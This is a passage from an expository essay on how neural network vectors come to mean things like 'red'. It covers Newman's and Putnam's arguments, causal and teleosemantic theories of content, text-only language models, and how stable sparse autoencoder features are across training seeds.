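In the irregular figure, all six distances are different. Red and yellow are 2 apart, yellow and green 1, green and blue 2.06, blue and red 1.5, red and green 2.24, and yellow and blue 2.5. Moving any name to another corner changes some of these distances, so we can locate red from the distances alone. Each point has a role that no other point could fill, as the number 3 does in arithmetic. In CIELAB, red, orange and blue also form an irregular triangle, with three different distances.

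This requires fairly precise distances. If another network puts blue at (0, 1) instead of (0, 1.5), its figure is a rectangle, and four labellings match the irregular figure about equally well. For example, the correct labelling ties with the one that rotates the rectangle by half a turn, because a rectangle looks the same after that rotation. More items usually help, because a larger set is less likely to be symmetrical. But eight hues evenly spaced on a circle allow 16 labellings, and a hundred would allow 200.

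An irregular colour space also limits how a person's spectrum could be inverted without detection. Kawakita and colleagues could match colours between people with typical colour vision using only their similarity ratings, so any large reshuffling of the 93 colours would fit the ratings noticeably worse. A person who had the usual experiences, but with red and green exchanged, should therefore rate some pairs differently. The remaining possibility, which no amount of irregularity excludes, is a person whose experiences are entirely unlike ours but arranged in the same way.

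### Newman's objection

The mathematician Max Newman made a general version of this point in a 1928 article in *Mind*. Bertrand Russell had argued the year before that we learn only the structure of the world from physics, and nothing about the intrinsic nature of things. Newman replied that if so, we learn almost nothing from physics, because any collection with enough members has any structure one likes.

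His proof applies to the four colours. We can pair any four things with them, say a spoon with red, a bicycle with yellow, Mount Etna with green and the letter Q with blue, and define the "separation" of two things as the distance between their colours. The spoon and the bicycle then have a separation of 2, and Etna and the letter Q have one of 2.06. Under this relation, the four things have exactly the structure of the irregular figure. So as long as there are four things, it is true that some four things stand in some relation with this structure. The figure's irregularity lets us work out which item is which only if we already know what the items are and which relation to look at, and Newman's objection is that we can't learn either from structure alone.

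It is fair and natural to object that "separation" is an artificial relation that nobody would use, but the objection gives up the claim that structure is enough. Requiring the relation to be similarity of appearance, or the items to be colours, adds something that the distances did not supply. The irregular figure could also be a map of four towns, with distances in kilometres, and distance is not an artificial relation. Russell conceded in a letter to Newman that he had not really meant to say that we know only structure.

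### Putnam's permutation argument

Hilary Putnam argued in *Reason, Truth and History* (1981) that we can change what every word refers to without changing the truth value of any sentence. He concluded that even names and whole sentences, which seem to fix meaning better than distances alone, aren't enough to fix it.

An imaginary world contains only a fire engine, a lemon and the sky. The table shifts the meaning of each word by one place.

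| Word | Usual meaning | Shifted meaning |
|---|---|---|
| fire engine | the fire engine | the lemon |
| lemon | the lemon | the sky |
| sky | the sky | the fire engine |
| red | true of the fire engine | true of the lemon |
| yellow | true of the lemon | true of the sky |
| blue | true of the sky | true of the fire engine |

"The fire engine is red" is true on both readings, since on the shifted one "the fire engine" refers to the lemon and "red" is true of the lemon. "The lemon is red" is false on both. The same method works for relations such as "bigger than" if we shift both members of each pair. It resembles the function-preserving changes to a network, except that here the change to the names and the change to the adjectives cancel out in every sentence.

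A language model trained only on text learns from the same sentences on both readings. The counts of neighbouring words, the ideal probabilities of the next word, and every distance between vectors are also the same. So if something makes the vector for "red" represent the colour of fire engines rather than the colour of lemons, it isn't in the text.

The common reply is that people see fire engines and call them red, and that this link between things and words rules out the shifted reading. Putnam answered that we can also reinterpret the words that describe this link. His critics object that the link itself fixes the meaning, whether or not anyone describes it, and causal accounts of meaning build on this idea. David Lewis proposed another constraint in 1984. He argued that properties that mark real similarities in nature are better candidates for what our words mean than properties that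 group things arbitrarily. This could help with "water" or "gold", but it probably helps less with "red", because what counts as red depends so much on human eyes and on a particular language.

### Does matching without labels escape?

Some results on agreement between networks are compatible with Newman's argument, though they can look like a refutation of it. Kawakita and colleagues, for example, matched most of GPT-4's colours with people's without using the names. They had chosen the same colours for both sides and asked both how similar the colours were. This fixed both the items and the relation, as Newman says one must, so they only had to work out which item was which. The result shows that the arrangement of colours by similarity is irregular enough to make this matching possible, and that GPT-4's version of it is accurate.

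Matching two sets of word vectors shows even less about meaning. Conneau and colleagues produced a Spanish–English dictionary from vectors alone. Someone who reads neither language could use the method to learn that "rojo" corresponds to "red" without learning that either word concerns colour. Jha and colleagues' translation between text encoders has the same limit.

Pictures are a more promising case, because a camera connects them with the things they show. Ramidi and Scharp describe work by Schnaus and colleagues, who matched vision networks with language models without using any examples of images paired with words. Ten classes of object can be paired in 3,628,800 ways, few enough for a computer to try them all. In a small test that did this, the best pairing was up to 100% correct. A classifier built with a faster version of the method sorted CIFAR-10 photographs with 51.1% accuracy,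 compared with 10% for guessing. The researchers had again supplied the same ten classes for both the images and the words.

Suppose that we leave this out and compare a set of 93 unlabelled vectors with many candidates, such as colours related by appearance, towns by distance and foods by taste. If only the colours fit, that would be strong evidence that the vectors have something to do with colour. There are 4,278 distances between 93 items, so a close match with a relation specified beforehand would be very unlikely by chance. Newman's artificial relations don't weaken this evidence, because we can construct them only after seeing the vectors. A structural match can therefore be good evidence of what vectors represent, but it doesn't follow that the match is what makes them represent it.

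The evidence can also mislead when two properties vary together. Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues warn in *Some pitfalls of measuring representational similarity using Representational Similarity Analysis* that different systems can have the same pattern of distances. For example, if tomatoes turn from green to red at a steady rate as they ripen, and their sugar content rises at the same rate, then a device that records colour and one that records sugar will give proportional distances between tomatoes. The correlation between the two sets of distances is exactly 1, although one device represents colour and the other sugar. Knowing which reading came from which tomato doesn't help. To tell the devices apart, we would have to break the link between colour and sugar, for example by painting a green tomato red.

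### From shared structure to meaning

Ramidi and Scharp build a theory of meaning on the agreement between networks. They distinguish several claims that writers about a "Platonic" representation tend to conflate: that networks of different kinds share a structure, that they share more of it over time, that the structure is accurate, that it is getting more accurate, and that it shows what reality is fundamentally like. They defend only the first and argue against the last. "Dragon" has nearly the same neighbours in English and Portuguese, such as the words for "serpent" and "monster", even though dragons don't exist. Some words also describe how things affect us. The same lukewarm water feels cold to a hand that has been warmed and hot to one that has been cooled. Philosophers since Locke have often classed colours with felt warmth, so a structure that all networks shared for "red" could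 be a fact about human experience.

Ramidi and Scharp's own explanation starts from Anders Søgaard's observation that words used together tend to refer to things that occur together. People who describe a hike write "mountain", "trail" and "camping" because they encountered these things together. Patterns among things cause patterns in what people experience, which in turn cause patterns in texts and pictures. Training turns the patterns in texts and pictures into vectors. Networks learn similar patterns because all their data come from the same experiences. Ramidi and Scharp then propose that this is also why a language model's words have meaning. In their view, the right patterns of co-occurrence are enough, provided that they "are caused in the right way".

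This proposal passes Newman's test only because it includes causal history. The shared pattern alone would fit any sufficiently large collection of things. The causal history determines which things and which relation the pattern came from, and it rules out Putnam's shifted reading if people wrote "red" because of fire engines. But if causes settle what words refer to, it is unclear what structure adds, which is the question Fodor and Lepore put to Churchland.

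One answer is that if causal links fix what a few words mean, the structure can then fix many others. In the square, knowing which corner is red reduces the eight possible labellings to two, because yellow and blue can still swap places. Knowing yellow as well leaves one, but knowing green instead still leaves two, because the swap doesn't move red or green. In general, however symmetrical the arrangement is, three known points that are not on one line settle every other point in a plane, and 4,097 suitable points do so in 4,096 dimensions. That is about 3% of a vocabulary of 130,000.

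Ramidi and Scharp describe an experiment by Aho and colleagues in which a program started with a set of words matched to pictures. Given two new words and two new pictures, it chose the pairing that best fitted their similarities to the ones it already had. It was right about 80% of the time when it started with 21 concepts and about 90% with 83, where guessing would give 50%. Ramidi and Scharp use the same idea to answer a thought experiment by Emily Bender and Alexander Koller, in which a clever octopus taps an undersea cable and learns to imitate two people's messages without ever having seen a coconut. They argue that an octopus with a camera could match its pictures to the words and work out what a coconut looks like. But the camera adds the causal link that the original octopus lacked, so the example doesn't show that the messages alone would have been enough. The word "dragon" is better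 evidence that relations among words can fix meaning. No dragon ever caused anyone to write the word, so its meaning has to come largely from its relations to words like "serpent", which do have causal links to real things.

The weak point is the phrase "in the right way". Ramidi and Scharp call their account a sketch and don't specify which causes count. Much of what determines where words occur has little to do with the things they name. Most sheep are white, but "black sheep" is a stock phrase. Writers seldom mention that blood is red, because every reader knows it. "Red" also occurs near "herring" and "tape". All these patterns have causes in human life and affect the words' vectors. A theory of meaning has to explain why fire engines count towards what "red" represents but red tape doesn't.

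## What else could make a vector mean red?

If relations among vectors can't determine what the vectors mean, something else must. Philosophers have looked to what causes a state, what evolution or training selected it for, how the rest of the system uses it, and how an interpreter would make sense of the whole system. We can compare these proposals using a network that classifies the object in a photograph as red or orange. It outputs "red" whenever its hidden state extends far enough in a certain direction, v, and we then call v active. v is active for red things, but also for some orange things in dim light.

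Most people would say that v means red and that the network is wrong about the dimly lit orange things. But v might instead mean "red, or orange in dim light", in which case the network is never wrong. A theory of content has to give a reason for choosing one meaning over the other.

### Causes

Smoke carries information about fire because fires cause smoke. In 1981 the philosopher Fred Dretske built a theory of knowledge and meaning on links of this kind. By his definition, a signal carries the information that a thing is red only if the signal makes it certain that the thing is red. Suppose we show the network 50 red things and 50 orange things, with ten of the orange things in dim light, and v is active for all the red things and for those ten. When v is active, the thing is only 83% likely to be red (50 out of 60), so v doesn't carry the information that the thing is red. It does carry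 the information that the thing is either red or dimly lit orange. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) points out that if a state had to carry information, in Dretske's sense, about whatever it represents, it could never misrepresent anything.

Mutual information, a looser measure used in *Representation in large language models* (Yetman, 2025), gives the same result. It is the amount by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Looking at v removes 0.61 bits of our 1 bit of uncertainty about whether a thing is red, but all 0.97 bits of our uncertainty about whether it is "red or dimly lit orange". If v meant whatever it carried most information about, it would mean "red or dimly lit orange".

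Jerry Fodor called this the disjunction problem. Landau and Keren also describe a related difficulty, which is that a causal chain has many links. Light from a tomato reaches a camera, the camera records pixels, and the pixels activate v. We can't tell from the causal facts alone whether v means the tomato's colour, the light or the pixels.

Dretske answered in 1981 that a state gets its meaning during a learning period, when a teacher makes sure it responds to the right things, and that errors become possible only afterwards. Fodor objected that no clear line separates learning from later use. He also argued that a dimly lit orange thing would have activated the state during the learning period too, if one had turned up. Many neural networks do have a clear line, because engineers stop changing the weights at some point, but this answers only his first objection.

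Fodor proposed that the mistaken link depends on the correct one, but not vice versa. Dimly lit orange things activate v only because red things do, and a better network could ignore them and still respond to red. However, v might respond to any patch of pixels with a red value more than twice its green value. Red things would then activate v only by producing such patches, and the patches would still activate v if red things stopped producing them. By Fodor's test, v would mean the pixel pattern. A defender could reply that red things produce many patterns, depending on the light and the angle, and that only their redness unites them. That may be true of a sophisticated network but not of a crude one.

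Agreement between networks doesn't solve the problem either. A second network might have a direction that is active for exactly the same photographs as v. This would happen if both directions represented red and both networks made the same mistakes, but also if both directions had the either-or meaning. Landau and Keren raise this objection to the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, arguing that alignment scores compare patterns of similarity but provide no criterion for what a state is about. They acknowledge a more modest reading of the hypothesis, in which networks converge only on a shared statistical model of whatever generates their data.

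They are less convincing when they cite Gröger and colleagues' correction for chance as a practical case of the disjunction problem, because that problem remains even if the agreement between networks is not due to chance.

### Function and history

A heart that stops beating still has the function of pumping blood, because past hearts helped animals survive by pumping blood. In the 1980s Ruth Millikan and others applied the same idea to meaning, in an approach called teleosemantics. On this account, a state means red if it has the function of indicating red, and it has this function because indicating red made such states useful in the past.

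For v, the relevant past is training. If the photographs had correct labels, training kept the link from v to the answer "red" because the link reduced errors on red things. Dimly lit orange things only added errors, so they don't explain why the link exists. So v means red and misrepresents dimly lit orange things. Such errors can be common. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (Coelho Mollo and Millière, 2023) notes that prey animals may often mistake harmless things for predators, because a false alarm does less harm than a missed predator. If training penalised missed red things heavily, v could likewise be wrong about most orange things and still mean red.

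This answer depends on which photographs were in the training data and how they were labelled. If no photograph showed an orange thing in dim light, "red" and "red or dimly lit orange" applied to exactly the same photographs. A network would have received the same correction at every step whichever it was learning, so its training history gives no obvious reason to prefer one. If there were such photographs, and people labelling them by eye called the orange things red, training rewarded v for those as well. Its function might then be to indicate what people call red in a photograph.

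Landau and Keren discuss another objection, Donald Davidson's "Swampman". Lightning strikes a swamp and happens to create an exact duplicate of a person, who behaves just like the original but has no history of evolution or learning. If meaning requires the right history, nothing in Swampman's head means anything. Nicholas Shea's 2018 theory allows functions to come from learning and design as well as evolution. Shea accepts that Swampman's states have no content when he first appears, but on his theory they can gain it once Swampman starts to learn from success and failure.

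A neural network could also have a Swampman, if a random number generator happened to produce exactly the trained network's weights. On a historical account, v would mean red in the trained network and nothing in the copy, although both have the same weights and give the same answers. Critics find this hard to accept. Training from another seed could produce a direction with quite different numbers but the same function, and that direction would mean red too. The historical account therefore allows v to misrepresent a photograph, but it provides no standard by which v's numbers could be wrong.

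### Use by the rest of the network

What a state means may also depend on how later layers use it, which researchers can test by experiment. Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, proposes three criteria for saying that a network's hidden states represent a property. The states must carry information about the property, the network must use this information to perform its task, and a state must be able to misrepresent the property.

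The test for information is a probe, a classifier trained on the hidden states. A successful probe doesn't show that the network uses the information. For example, a probe might identify which camera took each photograph, even though no later layer uses this. Harding therefore adds two interventions. "Ablate" removes the information from the hidden state while changing as little else as possible. If the network then does worse, it was using the information. "Correct" replaces a wrong value with the right one, to test whether this fixes the network's mistake.

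If the network's answer depends only on v, the interventions have these results on the 100 photographs:

| Change to v | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| None | 90 |
| Same value for every photograph (ablate) | 50 |
| Right value for the ten dimly lit orange things (correct) | 100 |

Harding gives an invented example in which the language model BERT classifies "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, and a researcher suspects that it has misclassified "waltzes" as a verb. If changing the hidden state to mark the word as a noun made BERT classify the sentence as grammatical, this would support the researcher's explanation.

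Harding's criteria can also help with the disjunction problem. Misrepresenting red can explain the ten failures, but misrepresenting "red or dimly lit orange" can't, because v already has the right value for that property in all 100 photographs and there is nothing to correct. But the ten answers are failures only because the task is to name the object's real colour. They could count as successes if the task were to say how the object looks in the photograph. The criteria therefore determine what v means only relative to a task, and people may disagree about which task counts when a network trains on one and then performs another.

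In a later version of the paper, Harding notes that some philosophers, such as Karen Neander, usually deny that a state misrepresents when only the environment is to blame. If every part of the network works as it should in dim light, then on Neander's view v might be right about the dimly lit orange things, and would mean something closer to how they look.

Yetman proposes a different set of conditions. A state represents a property if it carries information about the property that the system can exploit, if exploiting it enables the system to behave in a reliable way that relates to the property, and if the state is part of the mechanism behind this behaviour. The conditions include neither error nor success. Yetman argues that someone who always holds a map of Toronto the wrong way round will reliably get lost, but still has a map of Toronto. By these conditions, v could represent something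 even if the network always gave the wrong answer. But "red" and "red or dimly lit orange" may both meet them, so the conditions are better for establishing that v represents something than for specifying what it represents.

Onoo, Nagano and Kamitani (2025), in *Readout Representation*, define a vector's content as whatever a chosen procedure recovers from it. They call the procedure a readout, although it doesn't have to be part of the network. If the readout returns "red" for a photograph of an orange thing, the vector misrepresents that thing. Many vectors can have the same content by this definition, as the paper's experiments confirm. Onoo and colleagues added noise to the image network VGG19's hidden states for pictures until the correlation with the original states was only 0.3. They then searched for the pictures whose own hidden states came closest to the noisy ones. In the lower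 and middle layers, the pictures they found still had a correlation of at least 0.9 with the original pictures.

A picture may have no uniquely correct vector, even within one network with fixed weights, because the definition leaves the choice of procedure to the researcher. A procedure that also used the photograph's brightness might recover "orange" from the same hidden state that the network treats as red, and the hidden state would then contain no error.

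### Interpretation

W. V. O. Quine doubted that there is always a fact about what a speaker means. In *Word and Object* (1960), he imagined a linguist who hears a speaker of an unknown language say "gavagai" whenever a rabbit runs past. The linguist could translate the word as "rabbit", but also as "undetached part of a rabbit", because one is present whenever the other is. Pointing doesn't help, since anyone who points at a rabbit also points at part of one. Asking whether this is the same gavagai as before doesn't help either, because the linguist first has to translate "the same". Quine concluded that two translation manuals could fit everything the speakers say and do and still disagree, and that there would be no further fact about which was right.

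v also allows two translations. One interpreter says that it means "red" and that the network judges colours badly in dim light. Another says that it means "looks red" and that the network's answer "red" means the same. Both predict the same answer to every photograph.

Donald Davidson thought that an interpreter should assume that speakers are mostly right about the things around them. Counting right answers alone favours "looks red", which might make the network right 100 times out of 100 instead of 90. But Davidson wanted interpreters to make sense of a speaker's sentences as a whole and to prefer attributing errors that are easy to explain, such as misjudging a colour in dim light. If the network also produced the sentence "it may look different in daylight", we would have a reason to prefer "red". But Davidson was writing about people with beliefs, and might not have thought that a single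 direction in a network could be interpreted at all.

He accepted much of Quine's indeterminacy but thought it harmless, and he compared it to using different temperature scales. If the temperatures on three days are 0, 10 and 30 degrees Celsius, they are 32, 50 and 86 degrees Fahrenheit. Both scales record the same facts with different numbers. For example, the second rise is twice the first on either scale (20 and 10 degrees Celsius, or 36 and 18 degrees Fahrenheit). But 30 is three times 10, while 86 is not three times 50, so "three times as warm" is a fact about the Celsius numbers rather than the weather.

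Temperature is a good model for the numbers in an embedding. Multiplying every vector h by an invertible matrix D and adjusting the readout to match is like changing from Celsius to Fahrenheit, and neither set of vectors is more correct than the other. But a thermometer that shows 25 °C on a 20 °C day is wrong, and it would be just as wrong if it showed 77 °F. Similarly, if position along a certain line in a network's vector space represents hue, and the network puts purple halfway between yellow and green, then purple is in the wrong place. Invertible matrices preserve midpoints, so purple is still in the wrong place in every equivalent version of the network.

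The comparison is more controversial for meanings. Celsius and Fahrenheit readings can stand for the same temperature, but a rabbit and a part of a rabbit are different things, and "red" and "looks red" apply to different objects. Davidson would say that the difference disappears once we allow for the rest of the translation, just as 20 and 68 stop conflicting once we know the scales. A critic can reply that an orange car at dusk either is red or isn't, whichever translation manual we use. Even if Davidson is right, we can attribute a difference to the choice of scale only if it cancels out elsewhere, and misplacing purple makes a difference that doesn't.

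### Models that learn only from text

The network with v received photographs, but a language model trained only on text looks up its input row for "red" whenever the token "red" occurs. The model's use of that row therefore correlates most reliably with a word, not a colour. In *Climbing towards NLU* (2020), Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued that a system can't learn meaning from text alone. They define meaning as the relation between an expression and what a speaker intends to communicate with it, and text contains only the expressions. They intended their example of an octopus tapping an undersea cable to illustrate this.

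They expected the octopus to fail when someone asked how to build a coconut catapult. Coelho Mollo and Millière respond that language models often give plausible answers to such questions, but they don't treat this as proof of meaning. In their version of the story, the octopus may answer so well that nobody ever notices it, and it is still an open question whether its messages are about coconuts.

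In *Meaning without reference in large language models* (2022), Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill argue, against Bender and Koller, that much of meaning comes from a concept's role among other concepts. They say we have to examine how a model's internal states relate to one another to find out whether it has captured this role. Coelho Mollo and Millière agree that capturing the role could be enough for words like "and", whose meaning may consist entirely of it. This approach is less promising for "red", because of Newman's objection that a pattern of relations fits too many things.

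The vector grounding problem, as Coelho Mollo and Millière call it, is the question of how vectors can be about anything outside the text. They distinguish several things that people call grounding, including links from words to sensory images and from words to other words. They argue that only "referential grounding" connects a representation with the thing it represents. To show that sensory data are not enough for this, they imagine implants that record everything millions of people see, hear and do. A network that learned to predict these recordings would not lack sensory links, but it would have access only to the recordings, just as a language model has access only to text.

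The published version, *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2026), gives two conditions for referential grounding, both from teleosemantics. The internal states must have suitable causal and informational links to things in the world, and selection must have given them the function of carrying this information. The links can be indirect. Most people have never been near enriched uranium but can still think about it, because they learned of it from others who had learned of it in turn. A language model's vector for "red" can be linked to red things in the same way, through text written by people who saw them.

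The function could come from fine-tuning, a later stage of training in which people rank a model's answers by standards such as truthfulness. A second network learns to predict these rankings, and the model is then trained to produce answers that this network scores highly. An internal state that survives because it helps to produce true answers has a function that depends on how things are in the world. Suppose a witness sees an orange car at dusk and writes that it was red. Training favours states that indicate the car's true colour if the people ranking the answers know it, but rewards the mistake if they believe the witness. As with photographs that people label by eye, the question is then whether the states have the function of indicating colours or of matching what people say about them.

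In a summary for the Brains Blog, Coelho Mollo and Millière argue more tentatively that predicting text may sometimes be enough without fine-tuning. Their best example is a model that learns to predict legal moves in a board game and develops states that track the position on the board. But the earlier moves determine the position, whereas text that mentions a car seldom determines its shade, so the example offers less support for "red". They also describe newer robot models whose training connects images, movements and success at a task. A robot that has to pick up the red block, and fails if it picks up an orange one, is closer to the cases for which philosophers developed teleosemantics.

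Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'?*, replies that such theories get their credibility from animal cases. A frog that snaps at shadows instead of flies goes hungry, so its survival depends on the flies themselves. A language model's training depends on people's judgements of text, and Cojocariu argues that the model only borrows its connection with the world from those people. The uranium example partly answers this, because people also borrow such connections from others. But someone who learns about uranium from a book already knows words like "rock" and "heavy" from experience, whereas a text-only model has learned no words that way.

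Cojocariu thinks that grounding comes from an organism's experience before language, as when a cat follows a mouse, and that no verbal test can distinguish grounding from a very good command of language. If so, a chatbot's answers can't count for or against his view, and the case for it has to rest on evidence about animals and children.

Wojciech Kryszak makes a different objection in a comment on the blog post. Engineers also tune simple controllers, such as oven thermostats, so that their internal states guide successful behaviour. The theory seems to imply that these states have meaning as well. Coelho Mollo and Millière could accept this, because they don't think a system needs a mind or any understanding of language for its states to have content.

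They also suggest that a model's states may have contents that match no human concept, because its training and standards of success are so unlike ours. Then v might mean some property of photographs for which English has no word, rather than "red" or "red or dimly lit orange". The network could still be right or wrong about this property, but not by the standard of the English word "red".

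## Do feature-finding tools recover one true set of features?

Researchers who look only for familiar concepts like "red" will miss any direction in a network that stands for a property with no English name. A sparse autoencoder learns a dictionary of directions without being given a list of concepts. It expresses hidden states as combinations of these directions, and researchers then check which texts activate each one. The directions often seem meaningful, such as one that responds only to adverbs like "often" and "sometimes". If every autoencoder found the same directions, they would be good candidates for the correct description of what a network represents.

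### How a sparse autoencoder works

Suppose each hidden state has two numbers and the dictionary has three directions of length 1: a = (1, 0), b = (0, 1) and c = (0.6, 0.8). The autoencoder rewrites the hidden state (3, 4) in three steps.

1. The encoder multiplies the hidden state by a matrix and adds a fixed number for each direction. If the rows of the matrix are a, b and c and the added numbers are zero, the results are 3, 4 and 5.
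2. A further function sets most of these results to zero, and what remains is the code. A TopK autoencoder keeps the k largest. With k = 1, the code is (0, 0, 5), and only c is active.
3. The decoder multiplies each direction by its number in the code and adds up the products. Here that gives 5 × (0.6, 0.8) = (3, 4).

Real dictionaries usually have many more directions than a hidden state has numbers. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) used dictionaries with 768 to 98,304 directions for GPT-2 Small, whose hidden states have 768 numbers.

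Training adjusts the encoder and the decoder to reduce a loss with two parts:

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ × (sum of the numbers in the code).

The first part is the reconstruction error, the squared distance between the hidden state h and its rewritten version ĥ. The second is the sparsity penalty, often called L1, and λ sets its weight. The state (3, 4) also equals 3a + 4b, but this version has a penalty of 7λ instead of 5λ. TopK autoencoders need no penalty because they limit the number of active directions directly. Designers also keep the directions at length 1. Otherwise, training could shrink the penalty without changing ĥ by making every direction ten times longer and every code ten times smaller.

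### What sparsity settles

Without the penalty, a dictionary would be as arbitrary as an embedding. As Yao and colleagues point out, any invertible matrix could mix its directions, and the reconstruction would stay the same if the code changed to match. The penalty removes most of this freedom. Suppose the dictionary contains only a and b, and every hidden state lies along one of them. The state (2, 0) has the code (2, 0). If we turn both directions by 45 degrees, its code becomes (1.41, −1.41), and the sizes add up to 2.83 instead of 2. The sum rises by 41% for every other state too. The only changes that never affect the penalty are reordering the directions and reversing a direction along with the signs of its numbers in the code. Most sparse autoencoders don't allow negative codes, which rules out the reversal.

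Mixing the directions of a good dictionary raises the penalty, by this argument, but the dictionary with the lowest penalty may still lack the features we want. Leask and colleagues give the example of a network that represents three colours and three shapes. Six directions are enough to describe every coloured shape, with two active at a time. An autoencoder with nine directions can have one for each combination, such as "blue square", and use only one at a time. If blue is (1, 0) and square is (0, 1), a blue square is at (1, 1). The penalty is 2λ if the autoencoder describes it as blue plus square, but 1.41λ if it has a direction of its own. The nine combinations therefore get a lower penalty, although colour and shape are the simpler features.

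The researcher also chooses the dictionary size, the penalty (or k), the seed and the measure of error. Yao and colleagues note that the error measure fixes a geometry for the hidden states, because stretching those states changes which errors count as large. This matters little in the residual stream, where the changes that preserve a network's outputs are close to pure rotations. But an autoencoder trained on attention keys could find different directions in two versions of a model with identical outputs.

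### Changing only the seed

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two TopK autoencoders on a feed-forward layer of the small language model Pythia 160M. Each had 32,768 dictionary entries (an entry is a direction together with its encoder weights). They trained both on the same eight billion tokens in the same order, changing only the random seed. They then paired each entry of one dictionary with an entry of the other, choosing the pairing with the highest average cosine similarity, once for the encoder weights and once for the decoder directions. They counted an entry as shared if it had the same partner both times, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. By this standard, the two dictionaries shared 42% of their entries. For a larger autoencoder, with 131,000 entries on Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30%.

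In a space with hundreds of dimensions, unrelated directions have cosines far below 0.7, which corresponds to an angle of about 45 degrees. Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026) checked this in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* by rotating one of two dictionaries at random, after which no pair reached 0.7. In the unrotated dictionaries, matched entries also tended to be active on the same tokens, with a median correlation of 0.90 between their activations. Entries that pass the 0.7 test are therefore mostly true counterparts.

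Training more autoencoders reduced the share of unmatched entries only slowly. With nine seeds, about 35% of the entries in a dictionary still had no counterpart in the other eight dictionaries. Many of these were easy to describe. One responded to abbreviated names of places and institutions in legal citations, while its closest match in another run responded to punctuation marks. Paulo and Belrose attribute the differences to the many local optima of the loss, which are solutions that no small adjustment can improve. They conclude that a dictionary is a "pragmatically useful decomposition" and not a complete list of the features the model uses.

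Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, think this is too pessimistic. They argue that researchers should aim for consistency between runs and report it routinely, since otherwise nobody can build on another group's interpretation of a feature. They measure consistency as the average absolute cosine over the best one-to-one pairing of two dictionaries. With suitable training, TopK autoencoders on a language model reached 0.80. This score is compatible with the low figures from Paulo and Belrose. If half the pairs have a cosine of 0.95 and the other half 0.65, the average is 0.80, but only half of the entries pass the threshold of 0.7.

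Song and colleagues also made artificial data from 16 known directions in eight dimensions, with three active at a time. A TopK autoencoder with the right size and k recovered the directions with an average cosine of 0.97, compared with 0.63 for a standard autoencoder with a penalty. In eight dimensions, two random dictionaries of this size would score about 0.6, so the standard autoencoder may have recovered almost nothing. But on real language models, Paulo and Belrose found that autoencoders with an L1 penalty agreed more between seeds than TopK ones. One possible reason for the reversal is that nobody knows the right size or k for a real model.

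### Agreement in 2026

In the largest comparison so far, *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 TopK autoencoders from different seeds on one layer of GPT-2. For each dictionary entry, they counted how many of the other runs contained a direction with a cosine of at least 0.7 to it. An entry reappeared in about 75% of the other runs on average, but most entries reappeared in either nearly all of them or almost none. The table compares designs that each have 16,384 dictionary entries, with about 60 active at a time. JumpReLU learns a separate threshold for each entry, and HierarchicalTopK trains one dictionary for several values of k at once.

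| Design | Variation explained | Entries found in at least 95% of runs | Entries found in at most 5% of runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 penalty | 83% | 81% | 0.3% |
| HierarchicalTopK | 88% | 72% | 3% |
| JumpReLU | 88% | 62% | 3% |
| TopK | 89% | 52% | 10% |

The designs that reconstruct hidden states better generally agree less between seeds. But with more entries active, JumpReLU explained 90% of the variation, as much as TopK ever did in this comparison, and 60% of its entries still appeared in nearly every run. Longer training reduced the share of entries that almost never reappear, but that share levelled off at about 8% after ten billion tokens.

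The value of k can matter even more. Lim and colleagues trained three autoencoders for each of three values of k on Pythia 70M. In both other runs, 64% of a dictionary's entries reappeared with k = 64, 56% with k = 128, and 3% with k = 256. The last figure is so low partly because only 21% of the entries were active often enough to study. They also found that a single run is often enough to predict which entries will reappear. Entries with close neighbours in their own dictionary were the most likely to reappear. This surprised Lim and colleagues, who had expected crowded regions to leave more freedom. They suggest that such regions may contain important concepts that every run has to represent.

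The amount of training data also affects agreement. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) compared autoencoders trained on up to 50 million hidden states of Gemma-2-2B with others trained on 500 million. Reconstruction was nearly as good with 50 million as with 500 million. Yet by Paulo and Belrose's criterion, a version of TopK trained on 50 million shared only 29% of its entries with the fully trained autoencoder, up from 2% with 5 million. For autoencoders with an L1 penalty, the share rose from 28% to 47%. Two dictionaries can thus reconstruct hidden states about equally well with mostly different entries. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field, similarly reports that often fewer than half of the features stay the same across seeds, although broader groups of related features may be more consistent.

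### Why some features don't come back

Gerasimov and colleagues found that rarely reappearing entries matter less to the network. Removing them harmed the reconstruction and the next-word predictions much less than removing a quarter as many stable entries. The unstable entries also tend to respond to surface details, such as capital letters or fragments of words.

But the directions that differ from run to run aren't just noise, because together they span much the same part of the space. For example, suppose a network represents hue as a position on a circle in a plane, and an autoencoder learns three directions for it, 120 degrees apart. Any hue is then a weighted sum of at most two of them. A second autoencoder could learn the same three directions rotated by 60 degrees and describe evenly spread hues equally well. The closest directions from the two autoencoders have a cosine similarity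 of only 0.5, so none would count as shared under the usual test, even though both sets span the same plane.

Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced this effect with artificial hidden states made from 100 known directions in 32 dimensions. Eighty could point anywhere, and the other 20 all lay in one plane. The autoencoders recovered the 80 in nearly every run, but the entries for the other 20 reappeared only about a quarter of the time. In GPT-2, however, the unstable directions are far from lying in a plane. Their effective dimension is about 450 to 500 out of 768, compared with about 620 for the stable ones. Gerasimov and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't shown that every unstable feature arises this way.

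They also trained autoencoders on a GPT-2 with random weights. Few features reappeared across seeds, so the agreement in the trained model reflects something that model learned. But automatically written descriptions of the random network's features still scored well when tested on new text. This weakens the common argument that a feature is real because people can understand it. The legal-citation entry that Paulo and Belrose found in one run may be a real feature that the other run missed, but its clear description doesn't establish this.

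### Larger dictionaries

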